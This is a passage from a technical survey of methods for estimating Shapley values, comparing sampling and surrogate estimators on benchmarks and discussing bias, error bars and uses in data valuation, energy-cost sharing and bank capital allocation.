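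The rule also affects how many predictions each evaluation takes. With a single baseline, an evaluation takes one. Mitchell and colleagues used the marginal rule with 100 background rows, so each of their evaluations took 100.

### Exact values for tree models

With few features, a program can calculate exact Shapley values by evaluating every coalition. Tree models allow exact calculation with many more features, and Witter and colleagues explain how this works for a single baseline.

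Each leaf of a tree holds a number, and the model returns the number of the leaf it reaches. Take a leaf with the number ℓ. Suppose that a of the features pass the tests on the way to it only with their actual values, and b others pass only with their baseline values. A coalition leads to this leaf exactly when it contains all of the a features and none of the b features. One of the a features therefore adds ℓ when it joins after the other a − 1 and before all b. One of the b features removes ℓ when it joins after all a and before the other b − 1. The leaf's contribution to the Shapley values is

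- ℓ × (a − 1)! b!/(a + b)! for each of the a features
- −ℓ × a! (b − 1)!/(a + b)! for each of the b features.

For example, a decision tree predicts 200 for small houses, 250 for large houses without a garden and 300 for large houses with a garden. The house to explain is large and has a garden, and the baseline house is small and has none.

| Leaf | Size | Garden |
|---|---|---|
| Large, with garden (300) | +150 | +150 |
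| Large, without garden (250) | +125 | −125 |
| Small (200) | −200 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 75 | 25 |

The two values add up to 100, the difference between the two predictions. By linearity, a program can add up the results over a model's trees and average them over the background rows. Mitchell and colleagues' models had 100 trees with at most 64 leaves each, so the program had to go through at most 6,400 leaves for each background row. Their largest model had 107 features, which form about 1.6 × 10³² coalitions.

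*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) also lists exact methods that use the structure of models other than trees, including linear models, Gaussian processes, graph neural networks and nearest-neighbour methods.

### A benchmark on eight datasets

Witter and colleagues compared estimators on eight datasets. For the four with 12 to 16 features, they trained neural networks and computed the exact Shapley values by enumerating all the coalitions. For the other four, with 30 to 101 features, they used random forests, which average the predictions of many trees, and computed the exact values with the leaf-by-leaf calculation.

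The error measure is the sum of the squared errors divided by the sum of the squared exact values. The table gives its square root, which is easier to interpret. A value of 4% means that the vector of errors is 4% as long as the vector of exact values. Each entry is for a budget of 40n evaluations and is the square root of the measure's average over at least ten runs.

| Dataset | Features | Permutation sampling | KernelSHAP | Leverage SHAP | Regression MSR with trees |
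|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 12 | 6.5% | 4.0% | 2.3% | 0.4% |
| Forest fires | 13 | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Real estate | 15 | 0.014% | 0.015% | 0.011% | 0.014% |
| Bike sharing | 16 | 7.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 3.3% | 4.8% | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Independent | 60 | 1.7% | 1.2% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| NHANES | 79 | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.02% |
| Communities | 101 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
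| Mean squared measure | | 1.48 × 10⁻³ | 8.76 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.57 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.35 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Square root of the mean | | 3.8% | 3.0% | 2.1% | 1.2% |

These errors are small for so few evaluations. A budget of 40n evaluations covers only about 40 joining orders, which the SHAP software library used in the benchmark draws as 20 reversed pairs. Plain sampling would give an error of 4% after 40 orders if the standard deviation of a typical feature's contribution were about a quarter of its Shapley value. In the voting and cost-sharing tests, the standard deviation was between 1 and about 40 times the Shapley value. The features in these models evidently contribute about the same amount whichever other features are present.

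The average squared error of permutation sampling is 11 times that of Regression MSR with trees. By the square-root law, permutation sampling would need roughly 11 times as many evaluations to match it. But 86% of permutation sampling's average squared error comes from the Adult and bike-sharing datasets, whose games have only 4,096 and 65,536 coalitions and don't need sampling. On the four larger datasets, the ratio is 3.6, and permutation sampling has a lower average squared error than KernelSHAP (3.7 × 10⁻⁴ against 6.4 × 10⁻⁴) and comes close to Leverage SHAP (2.8 × 10⁻⁴).

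KernelSHAP's poor average on the larger datasets is due to the breast cancer data, where its squared error was more than twice that of permutation sampling. Leverage SHAP fits the same kind of linear formula as KernelSHAP and did much better on these data, so the choice of coalitions probably explains much of the difference.

### The dataset matters more than the method

The squared error of permutation sampling is about 2 × 10⁻⁸ on the real estate data and 6 × 10⁻³ on the bike-sharing data, which is nearly 300,000 times as large. The four methods usually differ much less from one another on the same dataset. The errors of the best and worst methods differ by a factor of less than 2 on the real estate data and about 10 on the bike-sharing data. The largest gap is a factor of 800, on the health survey NHANES.

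All four methods are almost exact on the real estate data. This suggests that each feature in that model adds nearly the same amount no matter which others are present. If so, neither the joining order nor the surrogate matters much. Someone explaining a new model doesn't know in advance whether it will behave like the real estate model or the bike-sharing one, so the average error on a benchmark is a poor guide to the error in any one application.

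The error also varies from run to run. On the Adult data, the mean squared error of permutation sampling is higher than the squared error of three quarters of its runs, because a few runs with large errors raise the average.

### When trees have too little to learn from

The ranking of the methods also depends on the budget. Witter and colleagues tried budgets from 10n to 640n evaluations. Regression MSR with trees did worse than KernelSHAP at small budgets because the trees had too few coalitions to learn from. At larger budgets it often did best, sometimes with a squared error several orders of magnitude below that of Leverage SHAP. A linear formula cannot represent interactions between features, so its fit soon stops improving, while trees keep fitting better as the sample grows.

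For very small budgets, up to about 5n, Witter and colleagues point to another tree-based method, ProxySPEX, which keeps only the strongest patterns in the fitted trees. Its developers found it more accurate than KernelSHAP in that range, but KernelSHAP was more accurate with moderate and larger budgets.

Part of the tree method's advantage comes from cross-fitting with ten surrogates. On the four larger datasets, fitting a single surrogate to all the coalitions instead raised the average squared error from 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.2 × 10⁻⁴, not far below Leverage SHAP's 2.8 × 10⁻⁴. Cross-fitting took 5.5 times as long, which matters if predictions are fast and fitting takes most of the time.

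With linear surrogates, the cross-fitted version had an average squared error 17% higher than Leverage SHAP's.

### Evenly spread orders

Mitchell and colleagues ran an earlier comparison, limited to methods that average marginal contributions. They trained tree models on six datasets with 8 to 107 features, explained ten predictions from each and repeated every estimate 25 times.

Among the existing methods, reversed pairs of orders had the lowest error on all six datasets. The others were independent orders, two versions of Owen sampling, and stratified sampling, which could be run only on the four datasets with few enough features. Reversed pairs are exact when no interaction involves more than two features, and the models in these tests were probably close enough to that for most of the error to cancel. Their advantage depends on the kind of game, since they can double the variance in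 a majority vote.

Mitchell and colleagues then compared their own four methods with reversed pairs:

| Method | Result against reversed pairs |
|---|---|
| Kernel herding and sequential Bayesian quadrature | Better with 8 and 10 features, worse with 90 and 107 |
| Orthogonal spherical codes | Similar in small samples, better in larger ones on all six datasets |
| Sobol permutations | Worse on four of the six datasets |

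The two methods in the first row did well with 8 and 10 features, where they are least useful because exact values require evaluating only 256 or 1,024 coalitions. The orthogonal method is the safest choice of the four.

The results were similar for small neural networks trained on the same data. Mitchell and colleagues had no exact Shapley values for these networks, so they used the average of 25 runs instead. They could have computed exact values for the three datasets with 16 features or fewer by enumerating the coalitions.

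They also tested an image classifier, ResNet50, on eight photographs. They divided each photograph into 256 square tiles, which were the players, and blacked out the tiles missing from a coalition. A sample of 100 orders took 25,700 evaluations and about 40 seconds on a graphics processor. Sobol permutations had the lowest estimated error for all eight images, while the other new methods were not clearly better than reversed pairs.

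Exact values were infeasible to compute with 256 players, so this test measured only how much the estimates varied between runs. That variation equals the squared error if a method is unbiased, but an error that recurs in every run does not show up in it. This leaves some doubt about the Sobol result, because Sobol permutations are unbiased only with proper randomization. They did much less well on the tabular data, where Mitchell and colleagues could check them against exact values.

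### Paired orders or paired coalitions

Mayer and Wüthrich compared permutation sampling using reversed pairs with KernelSHAP using complementary pairs of coalitions. Their games were formulas instead of trained models. Each player has a fixed number, and a coalition's worth is the exponential of the sum of its members' numbers, so every player's contribution depends on which other players are in the coalition.

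With ten players, a pair of orders gave a clearly lower variance than a pair of coalitions. But a pair of orders takes about 20 evaluations, compared with two for a pair of coalitions. After adjusting for this, Mayer and Wüthrich found KernelSHAP more efficient.

With four players, they describe the two methods as roughly equal per sampled pair, with total variances of 0.00151 for KernelSHAP and 0.00165 for permutation sampling. But the KernelSHAP figure omits one of the four players. Including that player raises the total to about 0.0022, so permutation sampling has the lower variance per pair here as well. However, a pair of orders needs six new evaluations in this game, so KernelSHAP still has less than half the variance for the same number of evaluations.

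This advantage does not hold for every game, as the breast cancer results show. Permutation sampling also has a property that KernelSHAP lacks. If the features fall into groups that don't interact with each other, every sampled order gives each group's exact total, because the contributions of a group's members add up to the group's full worth even if other features join in between.

Mayer and Wüthrich illustrate this with five players. Players 1 and 2 interact only with each other, and so do players 3, 4 and 5.

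| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 | Player 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact value | −0.815 | −0.183 | −1.112 | 0.600 | 0.784 |
| One order and its reverse | −0.815 | −0.183 | −1.552 | 1.481 | 0.343 |

A single reversed pair gives players 1 and 2 their exact values, because they interact only as a pair. The estimates for the other three are far off, but their total of 0.272 is correct. KernelSHAP estimated player 1's value at −0.859 after 100 samples, although the game has only 32 coalitions.

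Fumagalli and colleagues explain why complementary pairs help KernelSHAP in so many tests. They prove that KernelSHAP with these pairs gives exactly the same estimates as a regression with an extra term for every pair of features. With 101 features, fitting that regression directly would involve 5,151 terms, more than the 4,040 evaluations the benchmark allowed. In their own tests, adding terms for larger groups of features reduced the error further.

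### Counting time as well as evaluations

All these comparisons fix the number of evaluations but ignore other computation, which favors estimators that do a lot of it. *ShaplEIG* is accurate for the number of evaluations it uses, but choosing the coalitions one at a time can take hours or even days. *ShapleyOG* reaches the same accuracy with up to 1,634 times less of this overhead. It saves time by modelling only the part of the game that determines the Shapley values, which is half the difference between each coalition's worth and its complement's, and by refitting its statistical model only occasionally.

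In *ShapleyOG*'s tests, the new method had a lower average error than Leverage SHAP and Regression MSR for the same total computing time if an evaluation took at least a tenth of a second and a few thousand evaluations were enough. Many tabular models return a prediction much faster than that, so simpler methods remain competitive for them.

### A small average error can hide a wrong ranking

People often use Shapley values to find the most important features, and an average error is a poor guide to whether the estimates rank those features correctly. Suppose three features have exact values of 10, 1 and 0.9, and the estimates are 10, 0.9 and 1. The error is 1.4% on Witter and colleagues' measure, lower than Leverage SHAP's average in the benchmark, but the estimates put the second and third features in the wrong order.

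*Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* measures rankings directly, in games whose players are training points. In the time the exact algorithm took, permutation sampling drew 3,000 orders and reached a median Kendall correlation of 0.79 with the exact ranking, so about one pair of points in ten was in the wrong order. Two runs differed on 179 of the 800 top-ranked points.

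Such mistakes don't always matter. In a test of finding training points with altered target values, the chance of ranking an altered point as more suspicious than an unaltered one was 96.2% with permutation sampling and 96.3% with the exact values. With KernelSHAP it was only 65.5%, not much better than guessing.

Some methods aim for a correct ranking instead of a small average error. *SHAP@k* (2023) looks for the k features with the highest values, but accepts a feature from outside the true top k if its value is within a chosen tolerance of the kth highest. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) keeps sampling until statistical tests support the order of the top features. In one example, marital status was so far ahead that its first 100 samples were enough, and further sampling went to features whose high rank was still in doubt.

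### Do tree models favor tree surrogates?

The four larger games in Witter and colleagues' benchmark come from random forests. With a single baseline, the worth of a coalition in such a game is an average of decision trees that split on whether features are in the coalition. A tree-based surrogate therefore has the same form as the function it approximates, which may help explain its very low error on NHANES.

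The neural networks provide some evidence against this concern. On those four datasets, Leverage SHAP's average squared error was 3.8 times that of the tree method, compared with 2.7 times on the random forests. But the neural networks had at most 16 features, and the budget covered between 1% and 12% of their coalitions. A surrogate can learn much more from a sample that covers this much of a game than from 4,040 of the 2¹⁰¹ coalitions in the Communities game.

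*TN-SHAP-G* (2026) reports a test in which neither the model nor the surrogate uses trees. The model classifies molecules represented as graphs of up to 20 nodes, and the surrogate is a tensor network, a compact formula built to follow the graph's structure. With 500 evaluations, the surrogate had a higher median accuracy than permutation sampling, and its accuracy varied a third to a fifth as much. Accuracy was measured by cosine similarity, which ignores errors that scale all the values up or down by the same factor.

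These games are also small enough to enumerate. Nobody has exact Shapley values for a neural network with a hundred unrestricted features, so the advantage of surrogates on such models has not been tested this way.

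## Studies of use where exact values are unknown

Most applications have no exact Shapley values to compare with, so users judge the estimates by other evidence:

- Repeated runs: a second run with new random orders gives slightly different estimates. Half the squared difference between two estimates equals, on average, the variance of one run.
- Error bars: the variation within a single run gives an estimate of the standard error.
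- Stable rankings: independent runs put the players in the same order.
- Success in a task: for example, training examples with low values turn out to be mislabelled.

None of these checks can detect a bias that all runs share. If a method makes every value 10% too low, the runs still agree, the error bars still shrink as the number of sampled orders grows, and the ranking is still correct.

### Stopping early in Data Shapley

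In *What is your data worth?*, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) call a training example's Shapley value its Data Shapley value. Evaluating a coalition means training a model on its examples and measuring the model's performance.

"Data Shapley: Equitable Valuation of Data for Machine Learning" uses permutation sampling with one change. The algorithm first evaluates v(N), the performance of a model trained on all the data. In each order, once a model trained on the examples so far performs within a chosen tolerance of v(N), the algorithm stops training models and counts all remaining contributions as zero. If it stops after 100 examples in orders of 1,000, it skips 90% of the evaluations, and these are the slowest ones because they train on the most data.

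Ghorbani and Zou justify truncation by noting that an extra example usually matters less when there is already a lot of data. But small contributions still count towards the average, so leaving them out adds bias. In the three-player game from the start of the report, players 2 and 3 are worth 23 together and all three are worth 25. With a tolerance of 3, an order stops if players 2 and 3 arrive first. Player 1 then gets 0 instead of 2 in two of the six orders, which lowers player 1's average from 5.33 to 4.67. More sampling doesn't remove this bias, because it brings the estimate closer to 4.67.

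The total of the estimates always stays within the tolerance of the correct total, but individual values can be further off because positive and negative contributions cancel in the total. For example, if some examples are mislabelled, a model trained on a clean subset can outperform one trained on all the data. In an order that begins with clean examples, the model's performance may rise to v(N) early, and evaluation stops there. The remaining examples are then assigned a contribution of zero, even though the clean ones would have improved the model further and the mislabelled ones would have made it worse.

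Ghorbani and Zou tested estimated Shapley values by using them to find mislabelled examples in three datasets. Checking examples from the lowest value to the highest, they found the errors with fewer checks than with leave-one-out scoring, which measures how much performance falls when one example is removed from the full dataset. With two of the three models, leave-one-out did about as well as checking at random.

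In another test, the players were 1,000 patients from the UK Biobank, and the model predicted who would develop breast or skin cancer. Removing patients in order from highest value to lowest made the predictions worse, while removing them in the opposite order improved the predictions. Both tests depend only on the ranking of the values, so they would give the same results if every value were half its correct size.

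The size and sign of the values matter more in a third test, which valued data from 22 health centres. The Nottingham centre's data got a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer. Ghorbani and Zou suggest that this is because its patients were unusual. Age is the strongest predictor in the whole population, but Nottingham patients with and without the disease did not differ significantly in age. This is plausible, but only an error bar can show whether sampling alone could have made the value negative.

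### Group testing

The 2019 paper *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, by Ruoxi Jia and colleagues, samples coalitions to reduce the number of models to train. The method is called group testing, after the medical laboratory practice of testing pooled samples from several people. It estimates the differences between players' values, then finds values that fit these differences and add up to the correct total.

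The method draws a coalition size k with probability proportional to 1/k + 1/(n − k), which is the same distribution that KernelSHAP uses, and then a random coalition S of that size. For players i and j,

φᵢ − φⱼ = Z × the average of v(S) × (1 if S contains only i, −1 if it contains only j, and 0 otherwise),

where Z = 2 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)). In the glove game, Z is 3 and all six coalitions of one or two players are equally likely. For A and B, the only coalition that counts is {A, C}, so the difference is 3 × 1/6 = 1/2, which is correct.

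The survey by Rozemberczki and colleagues gives the number of evaluations this method needs as proportional to √n (log n)², which is too low. If all worths are close to 1, the variance of each estimated difference is about 2Z divided by the number of evaluations, and Z grows like log n. Keeping the total error across n players fixed therefore takes at least on the order of n log n evaluations. A guarantee that covers all pairs of players adds another factor of log n, giving n (log n)². With 1,000 players, this is about 32 times the survey's figure.

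In a 2023 note on the method, Wang and Jia improved the analysis and simplified the algorithm by adding an extra player who contributes nothing. Because the extra player's value is zero, each other player's value equals the difference between the two. They also pointed out that the method does not fully reuse its samples. A sampled coalition helps estimate the difference between two players' values only if it contains exactly one of them, which happens in about 13% of draws when there are 1,000 players.

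Group testing looks efficient mainly when compared with a worst-case bound for permutation sampling. If extra data never make the model worse, the error of permutation sampling is much smaller than that bound. With 1,000 examples and coalition worths near 0.9, group testing has at least 15 times the total squared error of permutation sampling for the same number of evaluations. Subtracting a typical worth from every coalition's worth first would remove most of this disadvantage.

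### How small the error must be with many data owners

When many people contribute data, each person's Shapley value is small, so a small additive error can still be a large relative one. In *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026) calculate how quickly the value of one owner's fixed dataset shrinks as more owners, drawn from the same population, join the game. They assume that a coalition's worth depends smoothly on the average features of its combined data.

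A dataset that joins k others of similar size makes up about 1/k of the combined data, so it changes the average features, and with them the worth, by an amount proportional to 1/k. The Shapley value averages over all positions, so with n owners it is roughly proportional to

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1))/n,

or about log n / n. The size of the dataset and how usefully it differs from the rest determine the constant. Tamine and colleagues prove that the remaining error is of order 1/n. If the constant is not zero, an estimate has a vanishing relative error only if its additive error shrinks faster than log n / n.

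They conclude that permutation sampling is accurate enough if the number of orders grows faster than n²/(log n)². This assumes that the variance of the contributions does not shrink as n grows, but in their model it does. A contribution to a coalition of k others is at most proportional to 1/k, so its square is at most proportional to 1/k². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is finite, so the average squared contribution over all n positions is at most of order 1/n. It is therefore enough for the number of orders to grow faster than n/(log n)². The table leaves out unknown constants, so it shows growth rates rather than recommended numbers of orders.

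| Data owners (n) | Scale of one value (log n / n) | Published condition: n²/(log n)² | With shrinking variance: n/(log n)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.046 | 470 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 0.0069 | 21,000 | 21 |
| 10,000 | 0.00092 | 1.2 million | 118 |

Tamine and colleagues noticed the shrinking variance in an artificial test with up to 3,500 owners, where the error of permutation sampling fell faster than they had predicted. Computing the exact values was infeasible, so they measured the error against their formula. The formula gives a rough check in very large games, but its relative error shrinks only like 1/log n, so it cannot be used to confirm that an estimate is accurate to within 1%.

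By the same formula, truncating every order of 1,000 owners after the first 100 leaves out about 31% of the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/999. This shrinks every owner's value by roughly the same proportion, so the ranking hardly changes. The total hardly changes either, because the owners' positive and negative values nearly cancel in this model. Truncated values can therefore work well for finding bad data but be unsuitable for paying data owners.

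### Error in the worths themselves

More orders reduce sampling error, but they do not correct errors in v. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley Context Pruning*, prove a bound that separates the two. Their system selects the sentences that a language model receives as context for answering a question. The players are the sentences, and a small neural network predicts the worth of any set of them. If all worths lie between 0 and B, and the network's predictions are never off by more than e, then with probability at least 1 − d every sentence's estimate is within

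B × √(2 ln(2n/d)/m) + 2e

of its true Shapley value. The first term is Hoeffding's bound for all players at once, and it shrinks as the number of orders m grows. The second term does not depend on m. It is 2e because a marginal contribution is the difference between two worths, each of which can be off by e.

Chen and colleagues use 50 orders by default for problems with about ten sentences. With d = 0.05, the first term is about 0.49B, nearly five times an equal share of the largest possible total. Evaluating all 1,024 coalitions would eliminate this term but require a little over twice as many evaluations. The second term may be a bigger problem. Chen and colleagues train the network only to give relevant sentences higher Shapley values than irrelevant ones. This training doesn't keep its predictions close to the true worths, and the size of e is unknown.

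Tests on the task itself measure the combined effect of both errors. The share of relevant sentences that the system kept rose with the number of orders. In one comparison, it exceeded the share kept with leave-one-out scoring only at around 400 orders, eight times the default. Chen and colleagues did not repeat their question-answering tests because of the cost, so small differences between methods in those tests could be due to chance.

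### When the data are themselves a sample

A training set is usually a random sample, and another sample would give different Shapley values. Kwon, Rivas and Zou (2021) point out in *Efficient Computation and Analysis of Distributional Shapley Values* that Data Shapley values apply only to one fixed dataset and can be unstable when the data change. They instead study the average value over random datasets.

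Jia and Pei (2026), in *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data*, consider data providers who share only random samples of their records, such as hospitals that supply 500 patient records per query. Each new set of samples defines a new game. The variance of the estimated average value is then

(variance between games + variance from sampling orders / orders per game) / number of games.

Jia and Pei conclude that variation between games is the main source of variance, because using more games reduced the variance so much. But using more games with the same number of orders in each also increases the total number of orders. The table compares the two ways of sampling ten times as many orders, in tests with ten players.

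| Games | Orders per game | Variance, artificial data (× 10⁻⁶) | Variance, wine-quality data (× 10⁻⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 91.6 | 100 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 11.2 | 62.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 7.7 | 11.0 |

On the artificial data, using more orders in the same ten games reduced the variance by a factor of 8, so most of the variance came from sampling orders. On the wine data, the reduction was only a factor of 1.6. With 100 orders per game, variation between games caused somewhat more than half of the variance on the wine data, which supports Jia and Pei's conclusion for that dataset. Exact calculation would have removed the part due to sampling orders, and it takes 1,024 evaluations per game, compared with up to 902 for 100 orders of ten players.

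For a fixed number of orders, using new data for each order gives the lowest variance. When access to records is limited, Jia and Pei suggest drawing one pool of records per provider and resampling from it to create many games. With a limit of 2,500 wine records, this reduced the variance by about 90% compared with four games based on fresh data. But with 1,000 orders per game, increasing the number of resampled games from 50 to 200 did not reduce the variance further (20.2 against 20.9 × 10⁻⁶). All the games come from the same pools, so they share any peculiarities of those pools. Variation between the games does not reveal the resulting error, which shows up only when the pools are drawn again.

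### Error bars for KernelSHAP

The square-root law gives a simple error bar for permutation sampling. KernelSHAP calculates all the values together from one regression, so it needs another method, usually the bootstrap. The bootstrap repeatedly draws coalitions at random from those already sampled, recalculates the Shapley values each time and measures how much they vary, all without new evaluations.

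The ordinary bootstrap is misleading when the program samples coalitions without replacement. Once the program has evaluated every coalition, the Shapley values are exact, but the bootstrap still gives a nonzero error because its resamples leave out some coalitions and repeat others. Aanes (2026), in *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation*, proposes a "Symmetric bootstrap" that corrects this separately for each coalition size.

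Suppose the program has sampled 20 of the 40 coalitions of one size. Since this is half of them, each bootstrap sample uses half of the 20, or ten coalitions, once. Of the other ten, it leaves out five and uses five twice. If the program has sampled all 40 coalitions, each appears exactly once in every bootstrap sample and the error bar is zero. An older method, the doubled half bootstrap, works similarly but chooses at random how many coalitions to use once.

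Aanes tested both methods by running the estimator 300 times on a model of life expectancy and comparing the error bars with the actual spread of the estimates. He also tested the error bars from shapr, a widely used package with its own version of KernelSHAP.

| Method | 5 features, 16 of 32 coalitions | 16 features, 402 of 65,536 coalitions |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric bootstrap | Sometimes slightly too small | Accurate |
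| Doubled half bootstrap | Poor | Accurate |
| shapr's bootstrap | Sometimes slightly too large | Too small for most features |

In the small test, about 50 of every 300 doubled half samples contained too few different coalitions to determine the Shapley values, compared with about 16 for the Symmetric bootstrap. The larger test is more relevant to practice, because the small test's five features need only 32 evaluations for an exact answer. In the larger test, both methods for sampling without replacement worked well, while users of shapr would have been too confident in most of their estimates.

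The model in these tests was linear, so error bars for more complicated models may be less accurate. Aanes also treats v as fixed, although the program estimates each worth with a regression, so the error bars leave out any error in those estimates.

### Dividing an energy bill

*Efficient Methods for Approximating the Shapley Value for Asset Sharing* (Cremers, Robu and colleagues, 2023) studies energy communities in which up to 200 British households share a wind turbine and a battery and divide the cost. A coalition's worth is its yearly cost for the turbine, the battery and electricity from the grid. Each evaluation simulates a year in half-hour steps, using real records of electricity demand and wind. The households' bills are also simulated.

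Computing exact Shapley values is infeasible for 200 households with different demand profiles, so Cremers and colleagues measured the approximation error by assigning each household one of a few typical profiles. If 180 households have one profile and 20 have another, a coalition's cost depends only on how many of each it contains. This leaves 181 × 21 = 3,801 different coalitions, few enough for an exact calculation.

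They then tested a sampling method that draws 1,000 contributions per household and concentrates on the positions where contributions vary most. For 200 different households, this would take up to 400,000 evaluations. The average error was 0.11% with this mix of households, or about 55 pence on a yearly bill of £500, and about 0.03%, or 15 pence, in two tests with four profiles. Real households differ more than these typical ones, so their errors could be larger.

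Even small errors can undermine trust, because a household that repeats the calculation gets a slightly different bill, and identical households can get unequal ones. Cremers and colleagues therefore propose a method without random sampling. For each household, it replaces all the others with copies of their average, calculates one contribution for each position and rescales the results so that they add up to the correct total. With 100 households, it calculates a tenth as many contributions as the sampling method.

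*Fair Cost Allocation in Energy Communities* (2025) describes another approximation, which treats similar communities as identical and then adjusts their shares for the size of their equipment without changing the total. The average error of this method was only 0.03% with two profiles, but it was slightly less accurate than sampling in an evenly mixed community with four. The error is a bias, so anyone who repeats the calculation will get exactly the same bills and will not detect it.

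Banks must hold capital against market losses, and they face a similar problem when they divide it among their business units. A bank usually needs less capital than its units would need separately, because some of their risks offset each other. Scaringi and Bianchetti (2025), in *Sharpening Shapley Allocation*, recommend exact Shapley values for a small number of units and permutation sampling for tens of units. They also note that some risk measures depend on only a few extreme scenarios, which makes v uncertain.

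A unit that reduces the risk of the others can have a negative Shapley value. If the bank does not want negative values, Scaringi and Bianchetti suggest replacing them with zero and rescaling the rest to the correct total. Shares of 60, 50 and −10 would become about 54.5, 45.5 and 0. With sampled values, this creates another bias. A unit whose exact value is zero will get some positive and some negative estimates, but only the negative ones are raised to zero, so its average charge before rescaling is about 0.4 standard errors instead of zero.

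### What ranking, explanation and payment require

A ranking is reliable only if the differences between players are larger than the sampling errors of those differences. If two players' values are estimated from the same sampled orders, the program can record the difference between their contributions in each order and calculate the standard error of the average difference directly. A bias that shrinks all values equally does not change the ranking, so truncation is often acceptable for finding mislabelled data. Success in the task is good evidence that a ranking is accurate enough, because the ranking is made for that task.

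An explanation of a prediction also needs the right signs and approximate sizes, at least for the most important features. Error bars show which of these estimates are reliable, but not whether v measures what was intended, which depends on how the program fills in missing features.

Payment is the most demanding use because every amount must be accurate in money terms, the amounts must add up, and the people who pay or receive them must be able to check the result. Bias matters even if it leaves the ranking unchanged. In the energy community, each household's bill is estimated from its own sample, so the bills may not add up to the total cost. With 200 bills of £500 and independent errors averaging 0.11%, the total would typically be about £10 above or below the correct £100,000, unless a final correction removes the difference.

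Publishing the random seed, the number that determines which orders a program draws, lets everyone reproduce the bills. But an operator who could choose the seed could try many and keep the one most favorable to a particular household. With 1,000 attempts, the lowest bill would be about 3.2 standard errors below the household's correct bill, or around £2 in this example. The members can prevent this by agreeing on the seed before anyone knows what bills it will produce.
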